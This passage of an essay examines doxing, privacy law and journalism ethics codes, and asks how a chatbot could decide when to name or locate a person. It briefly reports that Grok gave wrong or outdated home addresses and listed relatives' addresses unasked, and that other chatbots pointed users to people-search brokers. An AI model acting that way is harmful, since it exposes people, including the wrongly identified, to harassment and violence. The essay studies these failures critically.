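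The Establishment's *The Ethics Of Doxing Nazis* discusses the professor's case and the common reply that correct identifications outnumber mistakes. They probably do, but that is a very low standard. If nine out of ten identifications were right, naming 200 marchers would still send angry strangers after 20 innocent people. The professor had an alibi, but nobody asked him for it. Courts also make mistakes, but they require much stronger evidence and let the accused answer before the punishment begins.

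A better reply is that people can dox more carefully. Activists shared guides to more accurate doxing after Charlottesville, and Loyola University Chicago's *The Ethics of Doxing Nazis* (2017) describes an activist website that checks claims before publishing them. Checking could prevent many mistakes, but it doesn't solve doxing's other problems. The website also publishes addresses and telephone numbers, according to Loyola's Center for Digital Ethics & Policy, so it may reveal too much even about people it has identified correctly.

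Douglas adds in *Doxing as Audience Vigilantism against Hate Speech* that people who name the wrong person have a duty to correct the mistake. Someone who posts publicly under their own name can try to do this. But a chatbot that has wrongly told a thousand users, in separate conversations, that the professor was at the rally may have no way to reach them again, and it may repeat the mistake to the next user.

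Chatbots also make the kinds of mistake that people made after Charlottesville. In Futurism's test, Grok often returned somebody else's details or an outdated home address. A model could wrongly match a face to a university's web page, or a car to a previous owner, and a user might trust that match more than a stranger's guess.

### Correcting a public lie

English law contains a narrower idea that has some of forfeiture's benefits and fewer of its problems. The model Naomi Campbell had told the public that she didn't take drugs. In February 2001 the *Daily Mirror* reported that she was addicted to them and attending Narcotics Anonymous meetings. It described her treatment and printed secretly taken photographs of her leaving a meeting in London.

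In *Campbell v. MGN* (2004), the House of Lords, then the United Kingdom's highest court, divided what the newspaper had published into five parts.

| What the *Mirror* published | Could it publish this? |
|---|---|
| Campbell was addicted to drugs | yes |
| She was receiving treatment | yes |
| The treatment was at Narcotics Anonymous | no |
| Details of the treatment, such as how long and how often she had gone | no |
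| Photographs of her leaving a meeting | no |

Campbell's own lawyers accepted that the newspaper could publish the first two facts. Because she had lied about drugs, the press was entitled to correct the lie, and it was only fair to add that she was getting help. The judges disagreed about the rest. Three of the five thought the details and photographs went beyond correcting the lie, and that publishing them could disrupt her treatment. They compared the details to information about any other medical treatment, which is private. The two dissenters thought the extra details were not very intrusive once the addiction was public, and that editors needed some freedom in how they told a legitimate story.

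The dissenters reasonably argued that readers may not believe a newspaper that reports an addiction without any details. But the *Mirror* could have kept the photographs as evidence in case Campbell denied the story. A chatbot needs them even less, because it isn't trying to make a story vivid.

Under this rule, the lie determines what people may reveal. Campbell's denial concerned drugs, so people could reveal the truth about drugs, but not her address or her other medical history. The rule also doesn't require anyone to decide how bad a person she was. It is narrower than the question about earlier conduct in *Axel Springer*, where the actor's interviews weakened his claim to privacy.

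The rule can still go too far if people apply it to every lie. A man who tells his colleagues he is happily married hasn't given them a right to learn about his divorce. Campbell's lie was public, and she benefited from the image it helped create. A politician who campaigns against tax avoidance while avoiding taxes is a stronger case for disclosure, because voters rely on what she says.

### How protection can return

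If people can lose privacy through wrongdoing, they may also be able to regain it. An early American case, *Melvin v. Reid* (1931), concerned Gabrielle Darley, a former prostitute who was acquitted of murder in 1918. She then married, became Gabrielle Melvin and lived respectably among friends who didn't know about her past. In 1925 film-makers released *The Red Kimono*, which told her story under her maiden name.

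A California appeals court let her sue. The judges held that the film-makers could use events from the public record of her trial but had no good reason to use her real name. The judges thought society should help people rebuild their lives. Nine years later, a different court gave Sidis, the former child prodigy, less protection.

In *Briscoe v. Reader's Digest* (1971), the California Supreme Court applied the same idea to someone who really had committed a crime. Marvin Briscoe had hijacked a truck in Kentucky in 1956. Eleven years later, *Reader's Digest* published an article that named him and described the hijacking without saying when it happened. His young daughter and his friends learned of the crime from the magazine and, he said, abandoned him. The justices agreed that the magazine could report the hijacking but thought a jury could find that publishing his name no longer served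 any public purpose.

The California Supreme Court abandoned *Briscoe* in *Gates v. Discovery Communications* (2004), deciding that it was incompatible with *Cox* and later U.S. Supreme Court rulings that protect truthful reports of public court records. Steve Gates had pleaded guilty to being an accessory after the fact to a murder in 1988, served his sentence and obeyed the law since. He couldn't sue a television company for broadcasting his role in the crime more than a decade later.

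*Gates* limits what American courts can punish, but it doesn't show that *Briscoe* was wrong about the value of a second chance. Here, as with the California test for newsworthiness, an AI developer can adopt a stricter rule than a court could impose on a publisher.

European law gives people with old convictions more help, at least with search engines. *GC and Others v. CNIL* (2019) began when four people in France asked Google to remove results from searches for their names. One had faced an investigation that ended without a trial, and another had received a prison sentence for sexually assaulting children. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that a search engine must consider such a request by weighing, among other things:

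- how serious the offence was and how the case ended
- how much time has passed
- what role the person plays in public life and how they have behaved in the past
- how interested the public is now
- what the page contains and how it affects the person.

This doesn't guarantee removal, even after many years. But the court added that if a search engine keeps the old results, it must arrange them so that the overall picture reflects the person's current legal position. If a man was arrested and later acquitted, people who search for him should find the acquittal before the arrest. That would have helped the former extremist when the people who exposed him got his dates wrong.

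Outside the law, people who have been exposed depend on goodwill to regain their privacy. One of Amarasingam and Galloway's participants had lost his job as a software engineer at Amazon after antifascist activists exposed him. When he told them he had left the movement, they asked him to speak to an activist they trusted, and removed the page after that person confirmed he had left. This was decent of them, but another group might have ignored him. In his later work, Douglas argues that doxing people who spread hate speech is justified only if they have a way back into society. A stranger who publishes a name can't promise that, because they don't control what others do with it.

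### The man convicted of fraud

The man with the old fraud conviction has a better claim to privacy than the marcher, although the marcher broke no law. He committed his crime twenty years ago, and he has served the punishment a court set. If he forfeited any privacy, his sentence is the best guide to how much. A chatbot that tells every neighbour who asks about the conviction adds punishment that no judge ordered.

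An American newspaper that found the conviction in a court file could probably print it today. Most of the considerations in *GC*, however, favour the man. The offence was not violent, much time has passed, he has no public role, and nobody is discussing the case. A model should therefore not volunteer the conviction or search for it when someone merely asks about him by name. If someone asks directly, it should reply as it would about any private person, so that the reply does not reveal whether he has a conviction.

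If he started selling investments to the public, his fraud would matter to potential investors, and a model should be willing to report it. The model should also say that the conviction is twenty years old and that he completed his sentence. If he advertised himself as never having been in trouble with the law, that would be another reason to correct him, as it was with Campbell. Neither selling investments nor making that claim would make his home address or health relevant.

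A woman he defrauded already knows what he did and may tell her own story, and a model can help her write it. Her past loss doesn't give her a claim to his current address. If he still owes her money under a court order, the model can explain how to enforce the order through the court.

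## How do journalists decide whom to name, and could a chatbot decide the same way?

Journalists' ethics codes are often stricter than the law, and an AI developer's rules can be too. The Society of Professional Journalists (SPJ, 2014) reminds reporters in its code of ethics that having legal access to a fact is different from having an ethical reason to publish it.

### What the codes ask

SPJ's code is voluntary, so nobody can punish an American journalist for breaking it. It is still influential, and many hundreds of newsrooms have adopted or adapted it, according to the Ethics and Journalism Initiative's *Updating an Unenforceable Ethics Code in a Skeptical Age* (2026).

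British newspapers and magazines that belong to the Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO) have agreed by contract to follow the Editors' Code, and they must print in full any ruling IPSO makes against them. The current version of the code, in the Editors' Code of Practice Committee's *The Code in full* (2025), differs from SPJ's mainly in its starting point.

| | SPJ's code (2014 version) | The Editors' Code |
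|---|---|---|
| Public figures | have less right to control information about themselves | have the same right to privacy as anyone, though their own earlier disclosures can weaken a complaint |
| Private people | have a greater right than people who seek "power, influence or attention" | no separate rule |
| Wrongdoing | reporters should think about the effects of naming suspects before anyone charges them | exposing crime or "serious impropriety" can justify an intrusion |
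| Harm to the person | reporters should weigh it against what the public needs to know, and consider how far and how long a story will circulate | an intrusion must be proportionate to the public interest, and there are extra rules for children, hospital patients and victims of sexual assault |

The British editors start with why anyone needs to know, rather than with who the person is, as SPJ does. Suppose a reporter learns that the film actor has a health condition. Under SPJ's code, the reporter would first assume that the actor has a weaker claim to privacy than most people. A British editor would have to justify the story as if it were about the private neighbour. If the actor has been advertising a cure that didn't work on him, both can publish. If he hasn't, the British editor is less likely to treat his fame as reason enough to publish.

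The Editors' Code mentions fame only in its clause on children, which says editors may not use a parent's "fame, notoriety or position" as the sole justification for publishing details of a child's private life. "Notoriety" presumably covers parents who have behaved badly, so the clause would protect the marcher's children as well as the actor's. Editors should also generally not identify the relatives or friends of someone accused or convicted of a crime, unless they consent or are genuinely relevant to the story. Grok listed people's relatives and their addresses without being asked to, which would have broken this rule even if everyone it was asked about had been a criminal.

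Editors must also leave out someone's sexual orientation or illness unless it is "genuinely relevant to the story", and the code allows no public-interest exception to this rule. An editor covering Oliver Sipple today would have to explain what his sexuality had to do with saving a president. The California judges thought the two were connected, so the rule might not have kept his sexuality out of the news.

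For many other intrusions, editors can appeal to the public interest. The committee's list includes exposing crime, protecting public safety and stopping the public from being misled by what someone says, which would cover Naomi Campbell's denials about drugs. It also includes contributing to "a matter of public debate", which an editor can claim about nearly anything. The procedural requirement is more useful. Editors who rely on the public interest must show that they reasonably believed publication would serve it and be proportionate to it, and explain how they reached that decision at the time.

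Broadcasters in Britain have a similar duty under *Section eight*, the privacy rules of the regulator Ofcom. They may infringe someone's privacy only if they can show why it was warranted in that particular case. A broadcaster that cites the public interest must show that it outweighs the person's privacy. Ofcom's examples of public interest again concern what the information would reveal, such as a crime or incompetence that affects the public, and not how well known the person is. The BBC doesn't make the final decision about its own conduct either. *Procedures for the consideration and adjudication of Fairness and/or Privacy complaints* describes how Ofcom will rule on complaints about the BBC's online material.

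These codes mostly judge one story at a time. Wragg (2026), in *Professor Arday Tragedy*, argues that the Editors' Code fails to stop the press from obsessing over one person, and proposes a new clause: "Journalists must not fixate on specific individuals without good reason." The code does ban harassment and persistent pursuit, but a newspaper can run dozens of articles about someone without doing either. "Without good reason" would need careful interpretation, since good investigative reporters often fixate on one person. The idea also applies well to chatbots. A user who asks forty harmless questions about a neighbour over a month may worry us more than one who asks a single rude question, and a model that judges each question separately won't detect the pattern.

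SPJ's members approved a revised code in October 2026, with 93% in favour, according to SPJ Colorado's *SPJ revises its Code of Ethics as journalism faces new challenges* (2026). The revision, the first in 12 years, covers fairness in reporting allegations, among other subjects. The drafters also addressed AI, but avoided the term so that the code wouldn't date. Under the draft described in CJR's *Revising the Ethics Code* (2026), journalists are responsible for their work whatever technology they use. A reporter who publishes the wrong man's name therefore can't blame the chatbot that supplied it. The draft doesn't specify who is responsible when a chatbot gives the name directly to a reader.

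### When to print a name

A name can be the most harmful and least informative part of a story. Suppose police arrest a man for shoplifting and the local newspaper prints his name. Readers learn almost nothing useful. If prosecutors drop the case a month later and the newspaper doesn't report that, anyone who searches for him in ten years will find only the arrest. SPJ's 2014 code asks reporters to consider the permanence of what they publish and to provide updates. A newsroom that knows it won't follow up on a minor case has a good reason to leave the name out.

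The decision can be even harder when the person has done nothing wrong. Ethics AdviceLine for Journalists discusses a baseball fan who deflected a foul ball and possibly cost the Chicago Cubs a trip to the World Series. News organisations named him, many people maligned him, and journalism classes still debate whether naming him was ethical.

The argument for naming him is that he affected a game a great many people cared about, and they wanted to know who he was. But he hadn't sought influence or attention, so he counts as a private person under SPJ's code, and reporters following the code shouldn't pander to "lurid curiosity, even if others do". Knowing his name didn't help anyone understand the game. The best defense of naming him is probably that somebody else would have done it anyway. That could excuse the second newspaper more than the first, although each newspaper that repeats a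 name makes it easier to find.

Anonymous writers cause a different kind of dispute, because they may have a lot of influence without having given up their privacy. Suppose a reporter discovers who runs two anonymous accounts with a million followers each, one ridiculing progressive teachers and the other conservative clergy. Each account's readers would probably call it doxing to name the writer they follow and accountability to name the other.

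Both writers sought influence, so SPJ's code gives them less control over information about themselves than it gives the neighbour. But that doesn't mean readers need their names. SPJ also asks journalists to support the open exchange of views, "even views they find repugnant", and some people will only express their views anonymously. A writer who is named might lose a job or receive threats, even when the name adds nothing to the argument.

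The Editors' Code suggests better reasons to name someone. If the supposed ex-teacher behind the first account is really a paid political consultant, the account is misleading the public. The reporter could then reveal the consultant's occupation and who is paying, and might not need the name. If the consultant is also advising a governor on schools, the name matters much more, because voters can't otherwise see who is influencing policy. An editor should apply the same reasoning to the second account and name just one of the writers only if they differ in more than their politics.

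Readers cause some of the harm that follows a story, and editors and their critics disagree about who is to blame for it. In a letter to a review of intimidation in public life, the Editors' Code of Practice Committee argued that the press should not be responsible for what online trolls do, and that action should be taken directly against them. It would be unfair to punish a newspaper for every threat a stranger sends after a legitimate story. But likely threats are among the consequences that SPJ tells reporters to weigh before they publish.

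### What a newsroom has

A developer could copy journalists' codes into a model's instructions in an afternoon, but applying them would be harder because they were written for newsrooms.

| What the codes assume | In a newsroom | In a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Someone checks the facts | a reporter finds original documents and questions witnesses | a model can search and compare web pages, but usually can't question anybody |
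| The person can respond | the reporter contacts them before publication | the target doesn't know that anyone has asked |
| Someone else reviews the decision | an editor can ask for more evidence or hold the story | the answer appears within seconds, unless the developer adds a review |
| A named publisher is accountable | the person can read the story, complain and sue | the company has a name, but the target never sees the answer |
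| Mistakes lead to corrections | the publisher can correct the same page that readers saw | each answer is in a separate conversation |

Real newsrooms often fall short of this. *Fair and accurate reporting of court proceedings* (Cochrane, 2026) describes the case of Beau Kerouac, a British filmmaker. A lawsuit filed in New York on 4 February 2025 accused him of serious fraud over a documentary. Three days later, *The Independent* published an article under a headline about an aspiring artist who had allegedly faked a Hollywood career to swindle investors. The allegations were false, and the newspaper apologised in open court and on its website on 8 October 2026, 20 months later.

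Kerouac was called a swindler for twenty months, but he could find the article, identify who had published it and get a public apology. If a chatbot had read the New York lawsuit and told a possible investor that Kerouac was a fraudster, he might never have learned why the investor stopped returning his calls.

The case also shows why a court filing is weak evidence. It reliably proves only that somebody made an accusation. A model summarising the filing should report who accused whom and look for what happened afterwards. If it can't find an outcome, it should report that and not treat the lack of one as a sign of guilt.

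Giving the target a chance to respond is the hardest of the five safeguards for a chatbot to reproduce. One phone call would have cleared the engineering professor whom people mistook for a marcher in Charlottesville. A chatbot could in principle email a target about an accusation, but this would alarm many people and reveal that someone was asking about them. It could also be dangerous if the requester is hiding from the target.

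A second review is easier, because a developer can have another model check any answer that names or locates someone and hold back the doubtful ones. The second model can't fully replace an editor, since two models trained in similar ways may make the same mistake and neither can telephone a witness. But the check would probably have caught Grok's answers offering strangers' home addresses, because the error was obvious.

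Developers can also record why a model revealed something, just as the Editors' Code expects editors to be able to explain why they published something. These records would help developers investigate complaints, but they would also create a new store of sensitive information about both targets and requesters, so developers shouldn't keep them casually or for long.

### Telling one person

The American privacy tort does little to fill these gaps because it requires publicity, and telling one person a fact doesn't count. Under comment a of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts § 652D*, telling a group counts if it is so large that the fact is substantially certain to become public knowledge.

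In the American Law Institute's examples, a creditor does not invade a man's privacy by writing to his employer that the man won't pay his debt, but does by posting the same kind of news in a shop window. In a third example, a cinema owner invades an actress's privacy by sending a thousand men letters that advertise a film with objectionable statements about her private life.

A chatbot's answer to one requester is most like the letter to the employer. The same answer given to a thousand requesters would look more like the thousand letters, which also reached their readers one at a time. But the cinema owner decided to write to all thousand men, while a developer has only built something that answers whoever asks. A court might or might not find that this difference matters.

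The rule makes some sense for gossip, which usually does more damage the further it spreads. It works badly for information about where to find someone. Suppose a woman has moved to another city to escape a stalker. Her safety depends on whether the stalker learns her address, not on how many other people do.

The institute noted that courts might extend the tort to simple disclosure, and that disclosing a fact can add to the damages for intrusion. That wouldn't help much against a chatbot that found an address on a data broker's website. Other laws may cover some of these cases, but a developer shouldn't assume that an answer is harmless because only one person will read it.

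### An accusation nobody can check

Suppose a user writes, "My ex-husband abused me for years. He has moved and I need to know where he lives." She gives his full name and the city. The model can search the web and could probably find the address.

If she is telling the truth, she may need to know which streets to avoid, or where a court should send papers. But an abusive man looking for the wife who left him could send almost the same message with the names changed. Asking for more detail won't help the model tell them apart, because he knows the history of the marriage as well as she does. An uploaded court order is better evidence, but the model can't ring the court to confirm it is real.

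A reporter who heard her story could meet her, read the police file, talk to neighbours and ask the husband for his side when she was safe. An editor might then publish the accusation, but the newspaper would still have little reason to print his address.

The model shouldn't assume that she is lying, and the argument for withholding the address doesn't depend on most requesters being dishonest. Suppose that 95 of every 100 people who make this request are honest, and five are abusers looking for someone who has fled. If the model answers everyone, it helps 95 people, many of whom could get help another way, and leads five abusers to people who are hiding from them. If it refuses everyone, some of the 95 are worse off, especially those whom the police have ignored. But a lawyer, a court or a domestic violence service can usually make up for the refusal, while nobody can undo an attack that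 the address made possible.

The model can still explain to her how to apply for a protective order and how to ask the court about serving papers on someone whose address she doesn't know. It can help her plan what to do if he appears at her work. If she is in immediate danger, it should tell her to call the emergency services. None of this requires the model to decide whether he is an abuser, and almost none of it would help a man who was trying to track down his wife.

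The model can also help her write about what happened to her. The Editors' Code requires the press to distinguish between comment, conjecture and fact, and she would benefit from doing the same. She can know firsthand that he broke her wrist in March, but she may be guessing if she writes that he has done this to other women. The model shouldn't add his employer, his new partner's name or old convictions that she didn't know about.

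Suppose instead that the man she accuses is the senator. Abuse by a senator would matter to voters, so the model should be more willing to look for court findings and careful reporting about it, and to describe what they establish. But his fame doesn't make her accusation easier to verify, or make it a better reason to give out his address.

Official action doesn't always settle the matter either. In November 2026 the High Court in London ruled that the Metropolitan Police had unlawfully arrested the headteacher of a private school and unlawfully passed private information to the media. *Case Law* (2026), on the media law blog Inforrm, reports that the local authority had received three anonymous communications. The court refers to him only as GDB to preserve his anonymity. A model that treated his arrest as proof of guilt would have wronged him.

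It could also wrong him now by working out who he is. The judgment describes him as the founder of a school he built up over decades, and a capable agent might be able to identify him from details like these. The model doesn't need to weigh his fame or conduct here, because a judge has already decided that readers can understand the case without his name.

### Should anyone defer to an algorithm?

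American courts usually let editors decide what is newsworthy. Carroll (2017) argued in *Making News* that this deference made less and less sense as social media companies took over choosing what people read. She was writing about the algorithms that select posts for a news feed, five years before ChatGPT, but her reasons are relevant to chatbots.

Carroll, a law professor at Georgetown, described the daily meeting at which a newspaper's editors pitched stories for the front page and questioned each other's choices. Judges deferred to the press partly because they assumed that some such discussion had taken place before publication. The engineers who design a news feed instead try to work out what each person wants to read and supply it. A story's place at the top of the feed therefore isn't evidence that anyone considered whether the story mattered.

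Courts have deferred considerably to the media. Carroll cites a study of cases from 1974 to 1984 in which people who sued over the disclosure of private facts won 2.8% of their cases against the media and 12% of those against other defendants. Both rates are low, though the two sets of cases may have differed in other ways.

She proposed that before a judge dismisses a case on grounds of newsworthiness, media defendants should have to prove that they really assessed newsworthiness before publishing and that the private fact had some value under the First Amendment, for instance because it helped people debate an issue or watch over the powerful. If they couldn't, the case would go on, and a judge or jury would examine the decision to publish in detail, with journalists as expert witnesses.

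One objection is that this would make judges into editors, which the California Supreme Court wanted to avoid in Ruth Shulman's case. Carroll accepted that courts might have to play that role. A small newspaper might also drop a good story because it couldn't afford to prove it had thought the story through properly. That worry seems serious for newspapers but much less so for large AI companies, which can afford to keep records and whose models aren't usually used to investigate anything.

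Her argument fits chatbots better than news feeds in some ways. A feed mostly passes on what others wrote, while a chatbot chooses which facts about a person to include and writes the sentences itself. If the facts came from a newspaper, an editor may have judged them newsworthy for that story, but didn't decide that they belonged in a profile of the same person 15 years later, next to a home address from a data broker.

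A developer, however, might be able to pass the first part of Carroll's test, because an engineer can require a model to consider a written privacy rule before it answers, which a news feed that ranks posts by clicks doesn't do. Whether considering a rule amounts to a real assessment depends on the rule. OpenAI's rule, for example, covers whether information is private and whether revealing it could cause harm, but not whether the public needs it, so a model that followed it perfectly could still fail the second part of the test.

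### The case for the machine

Editors have weaknesses that a model might avoid. They work to deadlines, compete with other newsrooms and have friends and enemies among the people they cover. Carroll noted that editors themselves had become more concerned with clicks. An editor who decides about the conservative account on Monday and the progressive one on Friday may apply different standards without noticing.

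A model can apply the same written criteria to every request, without competitive pressure to publish first. Developers can also test it in a way that nobody can test an editor, by sending the same request thousands of times and changing only the person's name or politics. If they find a bias and manage to correct it, the correction applies to every user at once. Experiments can show whether current models are in fact this consistent.

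By contrast, Jackie Padilla, a journalist on the committee that revised SPJ's code, argues in the Ethics and Journalism Initiative's *Should Current Events Affect America’s Most Influential Journalism Ethics Code?* that AI can't replace human judgment, context or lived experience. Her claim may be too sweeping. It doesn't take much lived experience to see that a viral video gives nobody a reason to know where the woman in it lives, and many experienced people have still published addresses.

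Her point about context is stronger. A perfectly consistent model would give the abused wife and the abusive husband the same answer, because their messages look the same. A reporter could investigate for a few days and then treat them differently. If a model's criteria are wrong, it will make the same mistake about everyone they cover, whereas a bad editor affects one newspaper and other newsrooms can disagree.

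Consistency is therefore most valuable where the right answer hardly depends on facts outside the conversation, as with withholding home addresses or giving out the telephone number of a senator's office. A model could well do better than many newsrooms at both. Consistency helps least when the decision depends on whether an accusation is true, because applying a rule evenly doesn't help a model that can't find out.

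## Is sympathy a good guide to who needs privacy?

A model that applied its rules evenly would sometimes protect people its users dislike. Many users would find that wrong, because a kind neighbour seems to deserve more privacy than a cruel one. Psychologists have studied this feeling mainly by asking when people approve of doxing or of *online shaming*, publicly condemning someone on the internet for breaking a norm. These studies help show how people judge a target, but the best evidence on whether disliked people need less protection comes from records of doxing, threats and violence.

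### Blame and pleasure

In two survey studies, one with scenarios and one in the field, Li, Cheung and colleagues (*Doxing on Social Networking Sites*, 2024) found that people's moral approval of doxing depended on a combination of how much they blamed the target, how severe they thought the doxing was, and how far they thought other people approved of it. Those who approved of doxing were also more likely to take part in it.

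The combination affects how people weigh harm. In *Viral Justice*, Cheung summarises the results as showing that the more people blame someone, the less they care about what doxing will do to that person. They approve of doxing less when it seems out of proportion to the offence, but blame changes what seems proportionate. Blame doesn't change the danger in the same way, because a violent stranger at the door is as much of a threat to a guilty person as to an innocent one.

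The original article describes the studies as surveys, although Cheung calls them experiments, so it is safer to treat the results as correlations. For example, someone who already wants to expose a person may decide afterwards that the person was to blame.

Barron, Woodyatt and colleagues (2023), in *Doing Good or Feeling Good?*, ran experiments with 225, 198 and 202 participants. Everyone read an invented news article about an Islamophobic incident and had a chance to respond. Participants' concern for social justice was linked to shaming the offender mainly through the belief that the offender deserved to suffer and through *schadenfreude*, or pleasure at someone else's misfortune. Those who cared more about social justice were not directly more likely to shame the offender.

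The researchers varied whether participants were anonymous and how other users had responded. Anonymity made no difference to the process, and the evidence on other users' responses was mixed. The researchers measured the beliefs and the pleasure but didn't vary them, so that part of the result is a correlation too. They didn't test whether participants would have gone easier on a more likeable offender.

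Muir, Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Examining the role of moral, emotional, behavioural, and personality factors*, studied the people who do the shaming. They surveyed 411 people, most of them Australian and three-quarters of them students. Personality and moral attitudes, together with background factors such as gender and time spent online, accounted for 39% of the variation in how willing people were to shame someone and 20% of the variation in how much they thought people who are shamed deserve it.

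Psychologists often express such results as Cohen's *f*², the explained share of the variation divided by the unexplained share. Here it is 0.64 for willingness, a large effect, and 0.25 for deservedness, a medium one. Background factors account for some of the explained variation. Personality and attitudes added 27 percentage points for willingness and 16 for deservedness.

After accounting for the other traits, Muir and colleagues found that more empathetic people were slightly less willing to shame anyone (a standardised coefficient of −0.12, where 0 would mean no relationship). But they were about as likely as anyone else to think that shamed people deserved it (−0.03, indistinguishable from zero). Perhaps empathetic people feel for the victim of the original offence instead. Being generally sympathetic doesn't seem to make someone much more generous towards wrongdoers.

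On average, participants disagreed with shaming someone, but they disagreed less strongly with the idea that shamed people deserve it. Muir and colleagues suggest that some people think a person deserves shaming but would rather let others do it. A chatbot might appeal to them because asking it a question feels much less aggressive than posting an address.

### Does the target's politics matter?

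Political scientists Scott Clifford, Lucia Lopez and Lucas Lothamer asked Americans in February 2024 to name the person in politics who was doing the most harm to the country. Joe Biden and Donald Trump each got 46% of the answers. The researchers then asked whether people would support acts against that person, from cursing at them to killing them. Nearly 20% supported sharing the person's location, according to Good Authority's *Very few Americans support actual political violence. Many more support intimidation* (2025).

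In a follow-up experiment, the researchers asked some people about aggression against an ordinary member of the other party, some about an unnamed leader of that party, and some about the person they had named as most harmful. Good Authority's *Here’s new evidence on American support for political violence* (2026) reports that people endorsed aggression much more often against the person they had named. This is good evidence that principles weaken when people have a particular enemy in mind. The exact percentages are less reliable, because people who answer surveys carelessly tend to report more support for violence.

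The experiment doesn't show whether people would treat someone on their own side differently. Zyla (2024) comes closer to testing this in *Partisan Bias in Episodes of Political Violence*. Participants read about a student who had doxed a professor and sent death threats. Zyla randomly varied whether the student's messages called the professor a Democrat, a Republican or neither, and then asked participants how severely the university should punish the student.

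*We judge political violence differently based on victim's party affiliation, study shows* (Dolan, 2024) reports on a study of 342 students in introductory politics courses. The students wanted a harsher penalty when the victim, a professor, belonged to their own party. When the professor belonged to the other party, they reacted much as they did when they didn't know the professor's politics, so the bias was extra concern for allies rather than less concern for opponents. The same bias would be hard to detect in a chatbot, because opponents would still get the normal level of protection while allies got more.

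Other experiments suggest that party loyalty has limits. In one, 3,402 people recommended jail sentences for invented participants in a violent protest, and each participant's party, age, race and actions varied at random. Democrats and Republicans largely agreed on the punishments, according to PsyPost's *Voters from both parties largely agree on how to punish acts*. Zhao (2025), in *Why do People Engage in Online Shaming?*, found in two experiments that people generally resisted a leader's call to shame someone as a punishment, even when they belonged to the leader's group.

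None of these researchers asked whether the same person would approve of doxing both a left-wing target and a right-wing target who had done the same thing. The Psychologist pointed to a similar gap when it covered a study of cyber vigilantism. An experiment comparing the two cases would be cheap to run. Until someone runs it, the claim that people excuse the doxing of their opponents rests on indirect evidence.

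### What doxers write about their targets

Snyder, Doerfler and colleagues studied doxing in *Fifteen Minutes of Unwanted Fame* (2017). They collected 1.7 million text files posted on Pastebin, 4chan and 8chan over about thirteen weeks in 2016 and 2017. Their software classified 5,530 of the files as doxes, and the researchers read 464 of those. Many doxers had added a note explaining why they did it.

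| Motive | Files | What the doxer wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Justice | 68 | the target had wronged somebody else |
| Revenge | 52 | the target had wronged the doxer |
| Competition | 7 | the doxer wanted to show off, for instance by exposing someone who claimed to be "un-doxable" |
| Politics | 5 | the exposure served a wider cause |
| None that the researchers could infer | 332 | |

Of the 132 doxers whose motive was clear, 120 accused the target of wronging someone. Some accusations were serious, such as scamming people on a forum, but others were as minor as stealing the doxer's girlfriend or boyfriend or seeking too much attention online. Some people doxed for "justice" had worked with the police. If a model gave people less privacy whenever a requester had a moral complaint about them, nearly all of these doxers would have qualified for its help.

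The doxers also usually published more than their complaint could justify. About 90% of the files included an address, and half included information about the target's family. A scammer's victims may have a reason to learn his name, but information about his mother doesn't help them.

The researchers recognised only five of the 464 targets as celebrities, while 53 were gamers, and the average age was about 22. These sites attracted young men who played games and hacked, so the figures don't describe doxing in general, and they predate chatbots. But they give some reason to doubt that doxing mainly happens to politicians and people in viral videos.

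The researchers measured harm by tracking changes to the targets' social media accounts. According to *First large-scale doxing study reveals motivations and targets for cyber bullying* (2017), a summary from New York University, 32% of the targets closed their Instagram accounts or changed the privacy settings, and 25% changed their settings on Facebook. After both companies introduced filters against abuse, the figures fell to 10% and 3%. The filters probably helped, but the researchers also collected files from more websites in the later period, so the two groups of targets may have differed. Nobody recorded how many targets lost jobs or had strangers come to their homes.

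### The argument from danger

Vance Boelter's notebooks show why an address matters. In June 2025, he went to the homes of four Democratic legislators in Minnesota. He killed Melissa Hortman and her husband, Mark, and shot State Senator John Hoffman and his wife, who both survived. The other two legislators were unharmed. Boelter later pleaded guilty, and in July 2026 a judge sentenced him to two life terms plus 40 years (Associated Press, *Man who killed Minnesota lawmaker Melissa Hortman sentenced to life*, 2026).

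Police found notebooks with the names of more than 45 state and federal officials, "mostly or all Democrats" according to the criminal complaint that KRDO quotes. Boelter had written Hortman's home address next to her name. He also listed eleven people-search websites. Gemini and ChatGPT named data brokers of this kind when Sherman asked them where to find an address.

It isn't certain that Boelter got the addresses from those websites. The Record quotes Jeff Jockisch, a specialist on data brokers, calling the evidence that he did "overwhelming", while the Minnesota Star Tribune described it as unclear. The list proves that Boelter knew where to look, but not which source gave him Hortman's address. The difference matters little for a chatbot's developer, since a model with web search can draw on all of these sources at once.

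Suppose Boelter had asked a chatbot that gave people less privacy when the requester disliked them. It would have been most helpful to him about exactly the people he wanted to kill. This is the basis for an argument that hated people may need the most protection:

1. Withholding an address does the most good when the person asking would use it to hurt someone.
2. People who would do that often hate the target.
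3. A person whom many people hate is therefore more likely to have someone dangerous asking about them.
4. So, other things being equal, being hated is a reason for more protection of locating information.

The argument holds even if few of the haters are violent. In surveys that Good Authority describes, support for murdering political opponents was around 3% before Charlie Kirk, a conservative activist, was killed in September 2025, and 1% afterwards. Far more people were willing to share an enemy's location, so someone who would never attack a politician may still give an address to someone who would.

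Threats against American politicians have become much more common. U.S. Capitol Police's *USCP Threat Assessment Cases for 2025* (2026) counts 14,938 cases of concerning statements, behaviour and communications directed at members of Congress, their families, their staff or the Capitol. That is 58% more than the 9,474 cases in 2024, and about twice as many as in 2022. A case can be much less serious than an attack, and better reporting may explain some of the rise. The Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, finds that attackers target the left and the right almost equally.

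Critics can point out that many attacks don't depend on knowing someone's home address. In January 2026 a man sprayed Representative Ilhan Omar with an unknown liquid at a town hall, and another punched Representative Maxwell Frost at a film festival, according to Axios' *Threats against members of Congress skyrocketed in 2025* (2026). Kirk was killed at an outdoor event his organisation had advertised. A politician who never appeared in public would be safer, but she couldn't do her job. The argument therefore works best for facts the public doesn't need, such as where she lives.

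Hatred is also a poor measure of how much danger someone is in. Biden and Trump were the most hated people in Clifford's survey, and the Secret Service guards them both. A state legislator has far fewer enemies, but usually no guards. The third step also leaves out people endangered by someone who adores them. The film actor's most dangerous visitor may be a fan who believes they are meant to be together. A model that judged risk by the requester's warmth towards the target would rate that fan the safest requester.

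The argument also doesn't justify hiding whatever made people hate someone. Threats against a senator are a reason to withhold her address, but voters still need to know how she voted, even if her vote provoked the threats.

### When sympathy is right

People usually feel sorry for a woman who has fled a violent husband, and they are right that she needs privacy. Most American states let survivors of abuse use a substitute mailing address so that their real one stays out of public records. Sympathy probably helped win support for these programmes. Telling developers to ignore sympathy would be odd, because it helps people recognise some of those in most danger.

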